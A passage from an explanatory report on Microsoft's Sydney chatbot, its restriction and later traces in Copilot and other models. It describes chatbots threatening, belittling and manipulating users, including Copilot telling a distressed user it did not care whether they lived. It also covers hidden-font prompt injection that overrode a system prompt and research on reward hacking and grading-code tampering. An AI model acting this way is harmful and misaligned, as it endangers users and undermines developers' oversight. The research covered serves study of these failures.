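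A company can train a model to claim or deny having feelings, so neither statement is much evidence of whether it has any. This weakens an objection that users who believed Sydney might be sentient could make, that a ban on discussing feelings would hide the evidence.

### How many people wanted Sydney back

Nobody can count the people who wanted Sydney back, because #FreeSydney had no organisation or membership. The only precise figure is the petition's 1,661 signatures, gathered over more than three years. It is a poor measure because people can sign online petitions under false names or as a joke. The petition also asked only for preservation, so some people who wanted longer chats or Sydney's return to Bing would have had no reason to sign. More than a million people had tried the Bing preview by 22 February 2023. If every signer had been one of them, signers would have made up about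 one tester in 600.

Figures for Bing's wider popularity are a poor measure of how many users wanted Sydney back. According to OnMSFT's *Bing Chat one month in* (2023), Bing's Reddit forum had risen into the top 5% of communities on the site by 7 March, and millions of people were waiting for access to the chatbot. But the forum's members included people who complained about Sydney as well as people who missed it. Microsoft said that most preview users had responded positively, according to Fortune, but did not say how many of them had encountered Sydney.

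Press coverage can make the movement look larger than the evidence supports. The articles by PiunikaWeb, Document Journal, Tangermann and Gizmodo together quote only about a dozen users, several of whom were complaining about short answers or lost functions. Use of the hashtag wasn't a reliable sign of support either. Photographs in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Free Sydney T-Shirts & Bag Screen Printing* (2023) show that staff at a Microsoft Bing event printed it on T-shirts and tote bags in August 2023.

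The demand for longer chats probably had the most support, since the cap affected every user. Enough people missed Sydney's character to fill a Reddit forum with posts for a few days. The number who seriously thought Sydney was sentient is unknown, and the press identified very few.

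## Character and predictability in Microsoft's later choices, February 2023 to 2026

Microsoft responded to the complaints on 21 February 2023, four days after it imposed the caps. It acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back, promised to work out how to restore them responsibly, and raised both limits slightly that day. It did not mention Sydney or the people who missed the chatbot's character.

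Over the next three and a half years Microsoft gave its chatbot more character again, but always a character that the company had designed.

### How the caps rose

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 17 February | No limit | No limit | Press reports |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | Microsoft's announcement |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | Microsoft's announcement |
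| 24 February | 6 | 100 | Press report; Microsoft's release notes for the session cap |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 | Parakhin's tweet |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | Mehdi's tweet |
| About 14 March | 15 | 150 | Mehdi's tweet; date uncertain |
| Mid-March | 20 | 200 | Press reports of a test that became permanent |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | Ribas's tweet and Microsoft's release notes |

Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023) dates the daily limit of 100 to 24 February. The increase to eight turns per session is known mainly from a tweet of 7 March, reproduced by OnMSFT (2023). In it, Parakhin apologised because sessions had dropped back to six turns the day before, and said eight was the normal length. Mehdi announced an increase to ten turns on 8 March.

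Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day* quotes Mehdi's tweet about the next increase. Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023) records a change on 14 March, probably the same one. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* covers the test of a 20-turn limit. According to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023), Microsoft then made that limit permanent and kept it until June.

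As with the original cap, accounts differ on whether the daily figure counts turns or sessions. In March, for example, Pureinfotech reported "120 sessions per day". The figure counts turns, since Microsoft's release notes for the June increase give 300 as the "total number of turns per day". Microsoft usually set the daily limit at ten times the session cap, enough for ten full conversations.

According to the June notes, users could also resume an old conversation that had reached the previous limit. In February, starting again had meant clearing the context, so Microsoft was now letting the model's earlier replies influence it after a break.

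Microsoft had blamed the strange replies on sessions of 15 or more questions. Its cap reached that number in March and was twice as high by June. Take the earlier invented case of a model that has a 2% chance of slipping out of character on each turn and never recovers. It would slip in about 10% of five-turn sessions and 45% of 30-turn sessions. To keep the risk at 10% over 30 turns, Microsoft would have had to reduce the chance per turn to

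1 − (1 − 0.02)^(5/30) ≈ 0.34%,

or about a sixth of its former value. The 2% is made up, but for any small starting rate, a cap six times as long requires a rate about six times lower.

Microsoft was unlikely to keep raising the cap if hostile replies increased with it, so it had probably made the model less prone to them through further fine-tuning, new instructions or the ban on certain subjects. Parakhin wrote on 7 March that the limit of eight "seems to be holding up fine", and the next day Mehdi credited "steady progress with quality of experience". Neither gave figures, so nobody outside the company can tell which change had the most effect.

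### Precise, Balanced and Creative

Microsoft also gave users some control over the chatbot's style. It had raised the idea in two parts of its 15 February post, before it introduced the caps. In the part about search, it said it was considering a toggle between precision and creativity. In the part about tone, it explained that the model sometimes mirrored its users and promised to look for "more fine-tuned control". The tone modes released around the start of March served both purposes.

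Microsoft described Precise as giving shorter answers that stuck to search, Creative as giving longer and more descriptive ones, and Balanced as somewhere in between. On 21 February the company had said Creative would be "more chatty", but by the release it had changed the word to "descriptive". The change may mean nothing, but chattiness was the trait in any of the modes that came closest to Sydney.

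Parakhin said the modes used differently fine-tuned models and different prompts, so a user who changed mode was probably talking to a different version of the model. Later in March, Microsoft tested a change that made Balanced faster and its replies shorter, without changing the other two modes. For a while, only Creative could generate images. Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat Increased Limits, Added More Travel Visuals* (2023) reports that Microsoft extended image generation to all modes in June.

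Some users hoped that one of the modes would turn out to be Sydney. MSPoweruser quotes one who had given up hope and said Creative mode produced "creative outputs without a personality". Microsoft let people adjust the chatbot's tone, which is only one part of a persona. MSPoweruser found that the chatbot was still evasive when users tried to provoke it.

A more basic difference between the modes and Sydney is that someone who selected Creative had a fair idea of what to expect, while the man who asked about *Avatar* had not selected anything. Part of Sydney's appeal was that it seemed unplanned, and a company can't easily offer that as a setting.

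MSPoweruser also reports that Lawrence Abrams of the technology site Bleeping Computer found four modes that Microsoft's developers were testing, called Sydney, Assistant, Friend and Game. When he told the chatbot about something sad, it gave him tips for coping in Sydney mode and was more sympathetic in Friend mode. "Sydney" here appears to be Microsoft's old name for the ordinary search chat, not the character.

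Some online accounts claim that Creative kept running the original model until Microsoft removed the setting in August 2024. The evidence for both claims is weak. A removal around that time is plausible, because Microsoft rebuilt the consumer chatbot that October. Creative is much less likely to have still been using the February 2023 model. Parakhin's description suggests that the modes already had their own training and prompts in March 2023, and Microsoft moved its chatbot to newer OpenAI models during 2024. Creative may have been derived from the model that produced Sydney, but different training could have made it behave quite differently.

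### Kevin Scott on the people who missed Sydney

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was more open about Sydney's admirers. Patel (2023) interviewed him for The Verge's podcast Decoder in *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on AI copilots, disagreeing with OpenAI*, published on 23 May. OnMSFT's *Sydney, Microsoft’s infamously unpredictable chatbot, could make a comeback* (2023) quotes the relevant remarks. Scott said that a Reddit forum called "Save Sydney" had appeared as soon as Microsoft acted, and that people who had found Sydney fun were "really irritated at us that we dialed it down". He added that staff had "very jokey" Sydney merchandise, so the printed T-shirts at the Bing event that August were evidently not the first Sydney merchandise.

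Scott described a possible way of personalising the chatbot. Users might one day be able to write part of the metaprompt themselves, and someone who wanted Sydney could then ask for it. He did not announce that Microsoft would put the February model back into Bing, although OnMSFT took his remarks to mean that he intended to reintroduce Sydney, and the episode's title also implies a comeback.

The result would probably have been an imitation. Even Sydney's original system prompt did not recreate the persona on OpenAI's public models, so a few lines from a user were unlikely to do so in 2023. But Scott's idea, unlike lifting the restrictions, would have shown the character only to people who asked for it.

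### What the character brought and what it cost

Sydney brought Microsoft attention, and probably some engagement and attachment as well. The available figures say very little about how much.

Over a million people had joined the waiting list by 9 February, within the first 48 hours, according to Digital Trends. The first widely shared screenshots of Sydney date from about 12 February, so Sydney didn't attract those people. They were signing up for a new kind of search engine from the makers of ChatGPT.

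Microsoft's best-known figure from the first week is that 71% of users gave the AI-powered answers a "thumbs up". It can't show that people liked Sydney, for several reasons:

- The figure covers "AI-powered answers" and appears in the post separately from the discussion of chat. It may largely reflect the summaries that Bing put beside ordinary search results.
- Only people who bothered to press a button are in it, and Microsoft didn't publish how many there were.
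- Most conversations lasted one to three turns, so most of the people rating answers had probably never met Sydney.
- Microsoft gave no matching figure for the weeks after the restrictions, so there is nothing to compare it with.

For the same reasons, the 71% doesn't show that users were content without Sydney. To measure the character's value, Microsoft would have needed to give similar groups of users versions with and without it, then compare how often each group came back, complained and got correct answers.

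There is some evidence that Microsoft saw commercial value in conversation for its own sake. In its post of 15 February, it described using chat for social entertainment as a case of new technology "finding product-market-fit". But nobody knows how many users were as attached to Sydney as Rael Hornby was.

The drawbacks are easier to identify, though no easier to measure. Sydney's character made the chatbot less reliable. Any chatbot of the time could get the date wrong, but Sydney took offence when the user corrected it, so the user could not fix even a small error. It also hurt Microsoft's reputation, since the company was asking people to trust the chatbot in place of a search engine. MSPoweruser speculated that keeping Sydney might also have led to legal trouble and losses for investors.

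Sydney could also have harmed users. The effects were fairly mild in the best-documented cases from February 2023, where Roose slept badly and O'Brien was stunned. A lonely or distressed person might have taken the threats or declarations of love much harder.

A rough calculation shows why this was a difficult decision. Suppose that a distinctive character adds a small benefit b to an ordinary conversation and does harm h in a fraction p of conversations. The character is worth having, for users as a whole, if

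(1 − p) × b > p × h.

If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly, it would have to do about 10,000 times as much harm as a typical good conversation does good to outweigh the benefit of the rest. A strange message that amuses its recipient does far less harm than that, but a cruel message to someone in a crisis could do much more, and a service with a million conversations a day would have 100 bad ones. Whether the harm outweighs the benefit therefore depends on how bad the worst conversations are, which nobody knew.

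Microsoft could have had good commercial reasons to suppress the persona even if most people who talked to Sydney enjoyed it. A company's reputation depends heavily on its chatbot's most shocking published conversation, which reaches far more people than ever used the product.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, defended releasing such systems early in general. Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* quotes him as saying that it was critical to show them to the world "while still somewhat broken", because developers needed the public's input to get them right. Bing's preview did uncover a problem that a year of testing had missed. But Altman's argument is for finding faults in public and then repairing them, so it does not support keeping Sydney once Microsoft had decided that the persona was the fault.

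Character and predictability can coexist. A person can have a strong personality and still be reliable, and Sydney's style was consistent from one user to the next. But users couldn't predict when the character would appear or whether it would become hostile to them. With better training, a company might be able to keep the liveliness and remove the hostility. Microsoft had no quick way of doing that in February 2023, and restricting everything was the safer choice.

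### Copilot gets a personality

Microsoft changed Bing Chat's name to Copilot in November 2023. Little of Sydney remained in public view, apart from some hostile replies that users reported in February 2024. In March 2024 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. His previous company, Inflection, had made Pi, a chatbot for friendly conversation. In October 2024 Microsoft relaunched the consumer version of Copilot as a product separate from Bing, with a voice mode and a deliberately warm tone.

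Fortune (2025) reported that by August 2025 Suleyman's team was working on giving the assistant humour and empathy and teaching it to recognise "comfort boundaries". In October, Microsoft released a large update. Its main parts included long-term memory, a conversation mode called Real Talk, and Mico, an animated character that appeared by default in voice mode (Particle.news, *Microsoft Rolls Out Copilot Fall Release*). Users could turn Mico off, or tap it to bring up a joke version of Clippy.

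Two of these features recall problems from 2023. Microsoft promoted Real Talk as a style that would challenge the user's assumptions. Sydney had done this too, but people had to choose Real Talk. Long-term memory let Copilot keep details about a user between conversations, and let the user edit or delete them. Bing Chat had falsely claimed to have such a memory in its conversation with yaosio.

Mico was a character in a different sense from Sydney. It was a coloured blob that reacted visibly while Copilot talked, and people could change its colours and appearance. The language model wrote the replies whether or not Mico was on the screen, so Microsoft could remove Mico without affecting them. Sydney's character existed only in the replies, and Microsoft couldn't remove it without changing what the chatbot wrote or preventing some conversations altogether.

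### Suleyman on AI that seems conscious

While his team was making Copilot warmer, Suleyman was also warning against building AI that seems conscious. In *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*, an essay published that August, Suleyman (2025) introduced the term "Seemingly Conscious AI" for a system that imitates consciousness so well that people can't tell the difference. He thought companies could build one within two to three years using existing methods and some that were still maturing. He saw "zero evidence" that current systems were conscious, but he worried that many people would come to believe AI was conscious, grow dependent on such systems, and campaign for their rights.

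He listed what such a system would need: fluent language, an empathetic personality, a long and accurate memory, claims to have experiences, a sense of self, apparent motives of its own, the ability to set goals, and freedom to act on them. He knew Microsoft was working on several of these for Copilot. He wrote that they make AI more useful and aren't bad in themselves, and summed up what he wanted as "personality without personhood".

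In the clearest passage, which Willison quotes, Suleyman says an AI should not claim "feelings or emotions like shame, guilt, jealousy, desire to compete", or arouse people's empathy by claiming that it suffers or wants to live independently. This would rule out most of what made Sydney famous, including its professed fear of losing its memories and its declarations of love to Roose. It would also make it hard to grant the wish that Scott had talked about in 2023, because a user who asked Copilot to be Sydney would be asking for the claims that Suleyman wanted AI systems never to make.

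Suleyman also suggested building in "moments of disruption" that remind users of a system's limits. The five-turn cap, which some users complained about, had done something like this by accident. A chatbot that forgets everything after the fifth message is hard to see as a continuous person.

Suleyman called the arrival of seemingly conscious AI "inevitable and unwelcome". The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Fortune, agreed that it should be avoided but not that it was inevitable, calling it "a design choice". They were partly answering different questions. Suleyman thought somebody would build such a system because anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits would be able to. Seth was talking about what technology companies decide to sell. One company's restraint can't stop a hobbyist, but it greatly affects what most people encounter, because most people use a few popular products.

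Both of them treated such a system as something people make on purpose. Suleyman said it would "not emerge" from the models by accident and would exist only if someone engineered it. Sydney is a problem for this view because there is no evidence that anyone designed it to profess feelings. Suleyman could fairly reply that Sydney fell well short of what he had in mind, since it had no memory beyond a session and could only write and search. But landhag69 and others were already wondering whether it could suffer. If the danger is that people will believe a machine has feelings, a model may need only some of the items on Suleyman's list to pose it, and may acquire them without anyone intending it.

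He also opposed research on "model welfare", the idea that people may owe moral consideration to AI systems that have a real chance of being conscious. He called it "premature, and frankly dangerous" because he expected it to do harm, such as encouraging delusions and distracting people from the rights of humans and animals. These are reasons to present such research carefully, but they don't bear on whether an AI system could be conscious. Suleyman himself noted that one survey counts 22 different theories of consciousness.

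### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In the same month as Suleyman's essay, OpenAI faced a much larger version of the protest over Sydney. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, until then the main model in ChatGPT. Many users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a companion. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because free users no longer had the option.

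OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for six months after users asked for it, but Microsoft never restored Sydney. This is probably partly because GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for more than a year and many people had built habits around it, while Sydney was available to a limited group for ten days. GPT-4o's admirers also included paying customers. The two models had nearly opposite faults. In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users too much. A company can restore an overly agreeable model without much fear that it will threaten a journalist, although excessive agreement may do more harm in the long run because users are less likely to notice it.

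### The end of Mico in Copilot's voice mode

In March 2026 Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, took over Copilot from Suleyman, who then concentrated on developing models. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Microsoft закрывает Mico через 10 месяцев после запуска* (2026) that Andreou told staff the app had to earn its place in people's daily lives. Microsoft then shifted its emphasis from the assistant's personality to practical work.

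The results reached users in August, when Microsoft started combining the consumer and business versions of Copilot. *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* (Herrera, 2026) describes this as a step towards a single "super app" for chat, coding and tasks the software carries out by itself. In the process, Microsoft dropped several consumer features, including group chats and podcasts. It also removed Mico from voice conversations ten months after introducing it, and kept it only as a tutor in Copilot's Learn Live feature.

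Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* says that Mico had helped the company learn about "warmth, expressiveness, and how people want to talk with AI", and that tutoring gave the character the most room to grow. Engadget's *Mico, Microsoft's weird lil' AI guy, has been demoted* compared this to telling children that the family dog has gone to live on a farm. Bishop (2026), in *Farewell, Mico*, listed Mico among the Microsoft characters that didn't last, after Bob, Clippy and Cortana.

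Microsoft more likely removed Mico because too few people needed it than because of how it behaved, although the company published no usage figures with the announcement. Unlike Sydney, which had been too unpredictable to keep, Mico was entirely predictable, and nothing in Microsoft's explanation suggests that it had upset anyone or that the company thought it unsafe. Microsoft was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and its business customers mattered more to that effort than Mico did. Herrera reports that the workplace version of Copilot had over 30 million paid seats.

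Copilot can still have a personality without Mico. Microsoft says it is still using what it learned from the character to shape the product. People can still talk to Copilot aloud, but they have lost their saved colours and looks, which Microsoft suggested keeping as screenshots.

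## Sydney's reappearance in Copilot and in other companies' models, 2024 to 2026

While Microsoft was designing new characters for Copilot, people kept announcing that Sydney had returned. They used the phrase for four different things, and the evidence for each is different:

- Microsoft's own chatbot wrote hostile replies. Copilot did this in February 2024, and news reports and screenshots document it fairly well.
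- A base model continued a text in Sydney's voice. A user of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B demonstrated this in public in August 2024.
- An assistant model played Sydney because a prompt told it to. Milička and Bednářová collected well over 2,000 texts of this kind.
- A model showed Sydney's traits although nobody had asked for them. The evidence for this is a handful of anecdotes.

Only unprompted behaviour would suggest that Sydney had changed what later models do by default. The other three could also occur if models can imitate Sydney but ordinarily don't.

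### Copilot's hostile replies of February 2024

In the last week of February 2024, Copilot users began posting replies in which the chatbot threatened or belittled them. Benzinga's *Microsoft's Sydney AI Makes A Comeback?* describes replies in which it claimed to control every device on the global network and demanded worship. "Do not resist me. Do not defy me. Do not challenge me," it told one user. In these conversations it called itself SupremacyAGI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual work a person can.

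In *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot*, Davalos and Bass (2024) report two cases that were more serious. A user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder asked Copilot to avoid a feature of its usual style because it would cause them pain. Copilot used it anyway, apologised, used it three more times and told the user that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Colin Fraser, a data scientist in Vancouver, asked Copilot about suicide. It answered that he had a lot to live for, then took this back in the same reply and questioned his worth.

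Microsoft investigated and said the replies came from a few prompts that users had written to get around its safeguards. It also said it had strengthened its filters. Fraser denied doing anything "particularly sneaky or tricky".

Microsoft's account fits the demands for worship well. The name SupremacyAGI was unlikely to come up independently in different users' chats, so the prompts they were sharing probably supplied both the name and the premise. The account fits Fraser's case less well, because someone in a crisis might ask much the same question without trying to bypass anything. However, Davalos and Bass describe only his question and the reply, and earlier messages could have made such a reply more likely.

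SupremacyAGI's replies resembled Sydney's in style. The commands to the worshipper are parallel sentences, and the reply to Fraser ends with an emoji and has three consecutive sentences that begin with "Maybe". But SupremacyAGI was a cruder character. It mostly claimed to rule the world, while Sydney had professed love, sadness and a wish for freedom.

The reply to Fraser turned from kind to cruel within a single message, so a long conversation can't explain it. A single reply can drift as a conversation does, because the model generates each word based partly on what it has already written. Something similar may have happened with the user with PTSD. Once Copilot had done what the user begged it not to do, the text showed an assistant ignoring a plea, which made a callous explanation a more likely continuation. This is an inference from how language models work, and Microsoft has not published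 its own analysis.

The source of the resemblance is also unclear. Copilot's model in early 2024 may have descended from the one that produced Sydney, or it may have learned the manner from Sydney's published replies. It may also have been unrelated to Sydney and shared only a habit of repetition. Benzinga wrote of a "hidden" Sydney persona inside Copilot, which goes further than the evidence. Davalos and Bass wrote only that the exchanges had echoes of the previous year.

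Some users wanted Microsoft to keep the new character, as others had wanted it to keep Sydney. When Benzinga tested Copilot, the chatbot asked the tester not to call it SupremacyAGI. A month later Microsoft announced "prompt shields", tools that detect and block attempts to manipulate a chatbot. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Creates Tools to Stop Users From Tricking Chatbots* (2024) reports that the tools were for developers building their own assistants in Azure AI Studio, and links them to Copilot's strange replies. The shields follow from Microsoft's view that the prompts caused those replies, and would do little to prevent a cruel answer to a sincere question.

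### How a character enters later models

Copilot belonged to the company that had created Sydney. Explaining how Sydney could turn up in another company's model requires a route from one to the other, and the public web provides it:

1. People publish Sydney's replies, along with news stories, jokes and arguments about them.
2. AI companies collect text from the web and use much of it as training data. Some of the Sydney material drops out in filtering, and a model that trains only on text can't learn from a screenshot unless someone has transcribed it.
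3. During training, the model has to predict each next token of a Sydney transcript. It does this better once it has learned how Sydney writes, so training moves its parameters in that direction. From the commentary, it learns which traits go with the name.
4. When a later context mentions Sydney, or looks like one of those transcripts, the model gives Sydney's kind of reply a higher probability.

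In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* (Gwern, 2024), Gwern returned to his early 2023 prediction that every article, tweet and screenshot a future model trained on would help to create "an easily-located ‘Sydney’ concept". Training changes the model itself, so the effect remains when the model has no web access, unlike the effect of Bing Chat's search loop.

The role-play view of language models makes it possible to state more exactly what such training could change. Suppose that a model's replies are a mixture of what different characters would write:

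P(reply | context) = Σ_c P(c | context) × P(reply | context, c),

where c is a character, P(c | context) is the weight the model gives that character in the present context, and the last term is how likely the character is to write the reply. Real models don't keep a tidy list of characters, so this is a simplification.

Training on Sydney's transcripts improves the last term for c = Sydney, so the model gets better at imitating Sydney. How often it does so by default depends on the weight it gives Sydney in an ordinary conversation. If that weight is one in a million, even a perfect imitation would appear in only about one ordinary reply in a million. A prompt that names Sydney pushes the weight close to 1, so the resulting text is evidence of how well the model can imitate Sydney, but almost no evidence of how often it would do so unasked.

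The two can still be connected. If much of the text about AI assistants in a model's training data describes them as resentful and threatening, the model may be more likely to behave that way when it acts as an AI assistant.

### The Llama demonstration of August 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024, as both a base model and a version trained to follow instructions. Mozilla's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B*, a page offering the base model for download, recommends the instruction-trained version as friendlier. According to thezvi's *Llama Llama-3-405B?*, Meta trained the model on 15 trillion tokens of text that ran to the end of 2023. That text could therefore have included more than ten months of writing about Sydney.

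On 2 August a Twitter user called xlr8harder posted a small chat program for talking to Sydney "inside" the base model. Such programs give the model a document that looks like a conversation with Sydney, and the model writes Sydney's next lines. In the best-known sample, the user asked Sydney how it felt about Kevin Roose these days, and the model wrote a rant of several paragraphs that ended "I hate Kevin Roose."

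The rant is good evidence that the model had learned Sydney's story from its training data. The user gave it Roose's name, and it added a grudge against him that the user hadn't mentioned. Any large model could improvise a bitter chatbot from science fiction, but that wouldn't explain a grudge against a particular newspaper columnist.

Gwern found the result unsurprising. Meta had been gathering large amounts of web data, a model of this size memorises a lot from few examples, and the base version had not gone through the assistant training that would have masked the character. He expected a stronger Sydney in Llama 4, because it would learn from images and much of Sydney's original text existed only in screenshots. He was less sure about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, because text written by other AI models was probably replacing web pages in their training data.

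The demonstration is little evidence of whether Llama 3.1 had inherited any of Sydney's hostility. The same base model would continue a dialogue with Sherlock Holmes in Holmes's voice, and that would not show that it shared his traits.

On 6 August the investor Marc Andreessen tweeted "FREE SYDNEY". Gwern saw this kind of joking as part of a problem with "warning shots", incidents that reveal a danger without causing serious harm. Many people say they will take the dangers of AI seriously after one, but he argued that such an incident will always look like a harmless bug to someone who isn't already worried, since by definition nothing terrible happens. Sydney's threats were funny because it couldn't carry them out, and by the time Llama could imitate them, they were also familiar. The argument is fair for the original episode but weaker for the Llama demonstration, in which a text predictor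 was asked for a famous character and produced it.

### Kevin Roose and the chatbots

At the end of August 2024, Roose wrote in a New York Times article, excerpted by Longreads, that for months after his story on Sydney, readers had sent him screenshots of chatbots that seemed strangely hostile when his name came up. He concluded that the systems had learned to associate him with a prominent chatbot's downfall and "saw me as a threat". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared his situation to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a powerful AI that remembers its enemies and punishes them forever.

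The association is very plausible. Sydney made Roose famous well beyond his usual readers, so their names would have appeared together repeatedly in the web text that a model learned from, often in articles that criticised how he had treated the chatbot. A model can repeat that criticism without regarding him as a threat.

His evidence is also weaker than it looks. Readers sent him the hostile replies and had no reason to send the polite ones. Some of the chatbots may have been summarising search results, in which case their replies had little to do with their training. His most striking example is the rant by "a version of Meta's Llama 3", which he presented as coming from a model with no connection to Bing. The rant appears to be the sample from the Sydney demonstration. If so, the model was writing as Sydney, and the rant doesn't show what an ordinary assistant would have written about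 him.

### Assistants told to be Sydney

People had been telling chatbots to be Sydney since shortly after Microsoft suppressed the character. Giardina's website, Bring Sydney Back, did this with instructions in an invisible font colour. The chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser read the page along with the user's messages, and the hidden instructions overrode its system prompt.

Milička and Bednářová turned the practice into a systematic collection. They asked models to write a very long fairy tale for a child about two animals, with a hidden meaning, and varied who was supposed to be telling it:

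- The default persona had an empty system prompt, so the model wrote as it normally would.
- Classic Sydney had the original Bing system prompt that leaked in February 2023.
- Memetic Sydney had a system prompt of three words, "You are Sydney". The model had to fill in the rest from whatever it had learned about the name.

The hidden meaning came from a list of six topics. The tale could be about anything the storyteller considered important for the child, about the storyteller's own situation, about the coexistence of humans and AI (listed twice, with each party named first once), about the ideal relationship between two AIs, or about the ideal relationship between two humans. The animals were an octopus, a whale, a duck, a shark, a turtle, a seagull and a hedgehog. Seven animals make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, so the full plan was

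12 models × 3 personas × 6 topics × 21 pairs = 4,536 texts,

or about six million words. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google's parent company Alphabet, DeepSeek and Meta. The researchers sampled all the texts at a temperature of 1.

Each model was supposed to write 126 tales per persona. As Classic Sydney, Claude 3 Opus refused 59 (47%) and GPT-4o refused 25 (20%). Claude 4.5 Sonnet objected that it was Claude and not Sydney, then wrote the tale anyway. Every model had trouble with tales about the storyteller's own situation when writing as Classic Sydney.

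The refusals probably had more to do with Microsoft's rules than with Sydney. The Bing prompt that governed the real Sydney is long and restrictive, and Claude 3 Opus apparently played Sydney freely when a three-word prompt gave it only the name. Classic Sydney's tales were also shorter in every model, and it tended to spoil the hidden meaning by explaining it at the end. These later models may draw more of the character from Sydney's name and reputation than from Microsoft's instructions.

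Sydney's repetitive style also reappeared. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's Memetic Sydney wrote a tale about a turtle and a hedgehog in which the hedgehog confesses, "I'm overwhelmed. I'm scattered. I'm insecure." The turtle has a matching series of short sentences just before. Milička and Bednářová cite the passage as an example of the style recurring without the sampling problems they suspect in the original. This would be consistent with the model having learned the style from Sydney's published replies.

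One passage is weak evidence for this, because children's stories are full of repetition and the default persona may write such sentences too. Milička and Bednářová did not count these sentences, and they don't claim to provide a full stylistic analysis. They built the corpus for other researchers to use, and they list as an open question whether the two Sydneys differ more from the default persona than from each other.

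The paper's description of the corpus is also inconsistent. It refers to 12 models but lists only 11. Eleven models would have written at most 4,158 texts, 378 fewer than the stated total, so either the list omits a model or the total is wrong. The list also names Gemini 2.5 Pro but gives the technical identifier of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model. Anyone comparing the models by age would have to resolve this first.

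That comparison could be informative, because the corpus includes GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which Milička and Bednářová contrast with newer models trained after Sydney became famous. Let r be how often a Sydney-like feature, such as runs of parallel sentences, appears in a group of texts. A simple measure of transfer would be

[r(Memetic, newer) − r(default, newer)] − [r(Memetic, older) − r(default, older)].

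If the newer models had learned the feature from Sydney, the name should affect them more than it affects the older ones, and the result should be clearly above zero. Newer models are also better at playing any role, so the test would need a further control, such as a prompt with an unfamiliar name. The prompt "You are Sydney" is also ambiguous, because Sydney is an ordinary first name. Milička and Bednářová did not run any statistical test of transfer.

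### Reports of Sydney's traits in unprompted models

Claims that Sydney returned without prompting are harder to check. Gwern mentions reports that models released after GPT-4 brought up their own status as language models unprompted, or wrote manipulative and threatening things as Sydney had. He names Claude 3 Opus and Copilot, and thinks both cases were "possibly" the result of Sydney's published conversations, given the timing. He gives no figures for how often this happened. The Copilot replies aren't a clear example of an unprompted return, because the best-known ones followed prompts that invited them.

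The *'Bing Sydney AI' directory*, a list of links on Gwern's website, includes two conversations with Google's Gemini. In one, from 2025, a user showed Gemini what ChatGPT had written about its code, and Gemini responded, going by the title, with jealousy, self-doubt and a plan for revenge. The other, labelled "Sydney ending", is about the problems of ageing adults. It is dated 2026, but so is Roose's 2023 transcript, so the date is unreliable. The list also includes an article about xAI's chatbot Grok and part of a technical report on the Chinese model Kimi K2. Inclusion means only that the compiler saw some connection with Sydney.

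Hostility alone is weak evidence of Sydney's influence. How much a reply counts for depends on the ratio

P(reply | model trained on text about Sydney) / P(reply | model trained without it).

For a plain insult, this ratio is probably close to 1, because the web text used to train models contains millions of quarrels. Jealousy of a rival is also a common theme, and the Gemini user had supplied the rival. A reply in which the model called itself a good Bing would have a very high ratio, but neither entry's description mentions anything so distinctive.

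Gwern expected the leading companies' models to contain strong versions of Sydney that would be hard to bring out in normal use. He also expected that anyone who brought one out with an elaborate prompt would be told that the prompt had created it. That objection would usually be correct, since a heavily prompted performance shows that a model can act like Sydney, not that it tends to. This makes his prediction hard to test. If Sydney appears, the prompt may be responsible, and if it doesn't, later training may be hiding it. Outsiders would need the base models, which these companies don't release.

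### Experiments on training text and default conduct

Researchers have tested the broader idea that training a model on text about badly behaved AI makes it behave worse when it is simply acting as an AI assistant. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that departs from what a model's developers intend.

In an early test from Anthropic, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model cheats by exploiting the way its work is graded and ignores what the user wanted. They generated two sets of documents about Claude, one in which it often cheats this way and one in which it never does. The documents discussed the cheating but gave no examples to copy. The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks designed to elicit cheating.

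In the largest model, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of cheating from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5%. In a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller model, the cheating documents raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2%, and the honesty documents lowered it to 2.9%. However, the cheating documents didn't raise the rate in one model in the series, and the honesty documents didn't lower it in another. In a programming test, Haiku also tried to overwrite the code that graded it in 0.09% of cases, up from 0.02%.

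Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models more realistic assistant training. Attempts to tamper with the grading code fell to zero or close to it, and most of the added deception disappeared. Slight increases in milder cheating remained, though some were too small to be sure of. The researchers described the work as preliminary and considered the quantity of text a key limitation. They had trained the models on roughly 150 million tokens of text about Claude's cheating alone, going through them three times.

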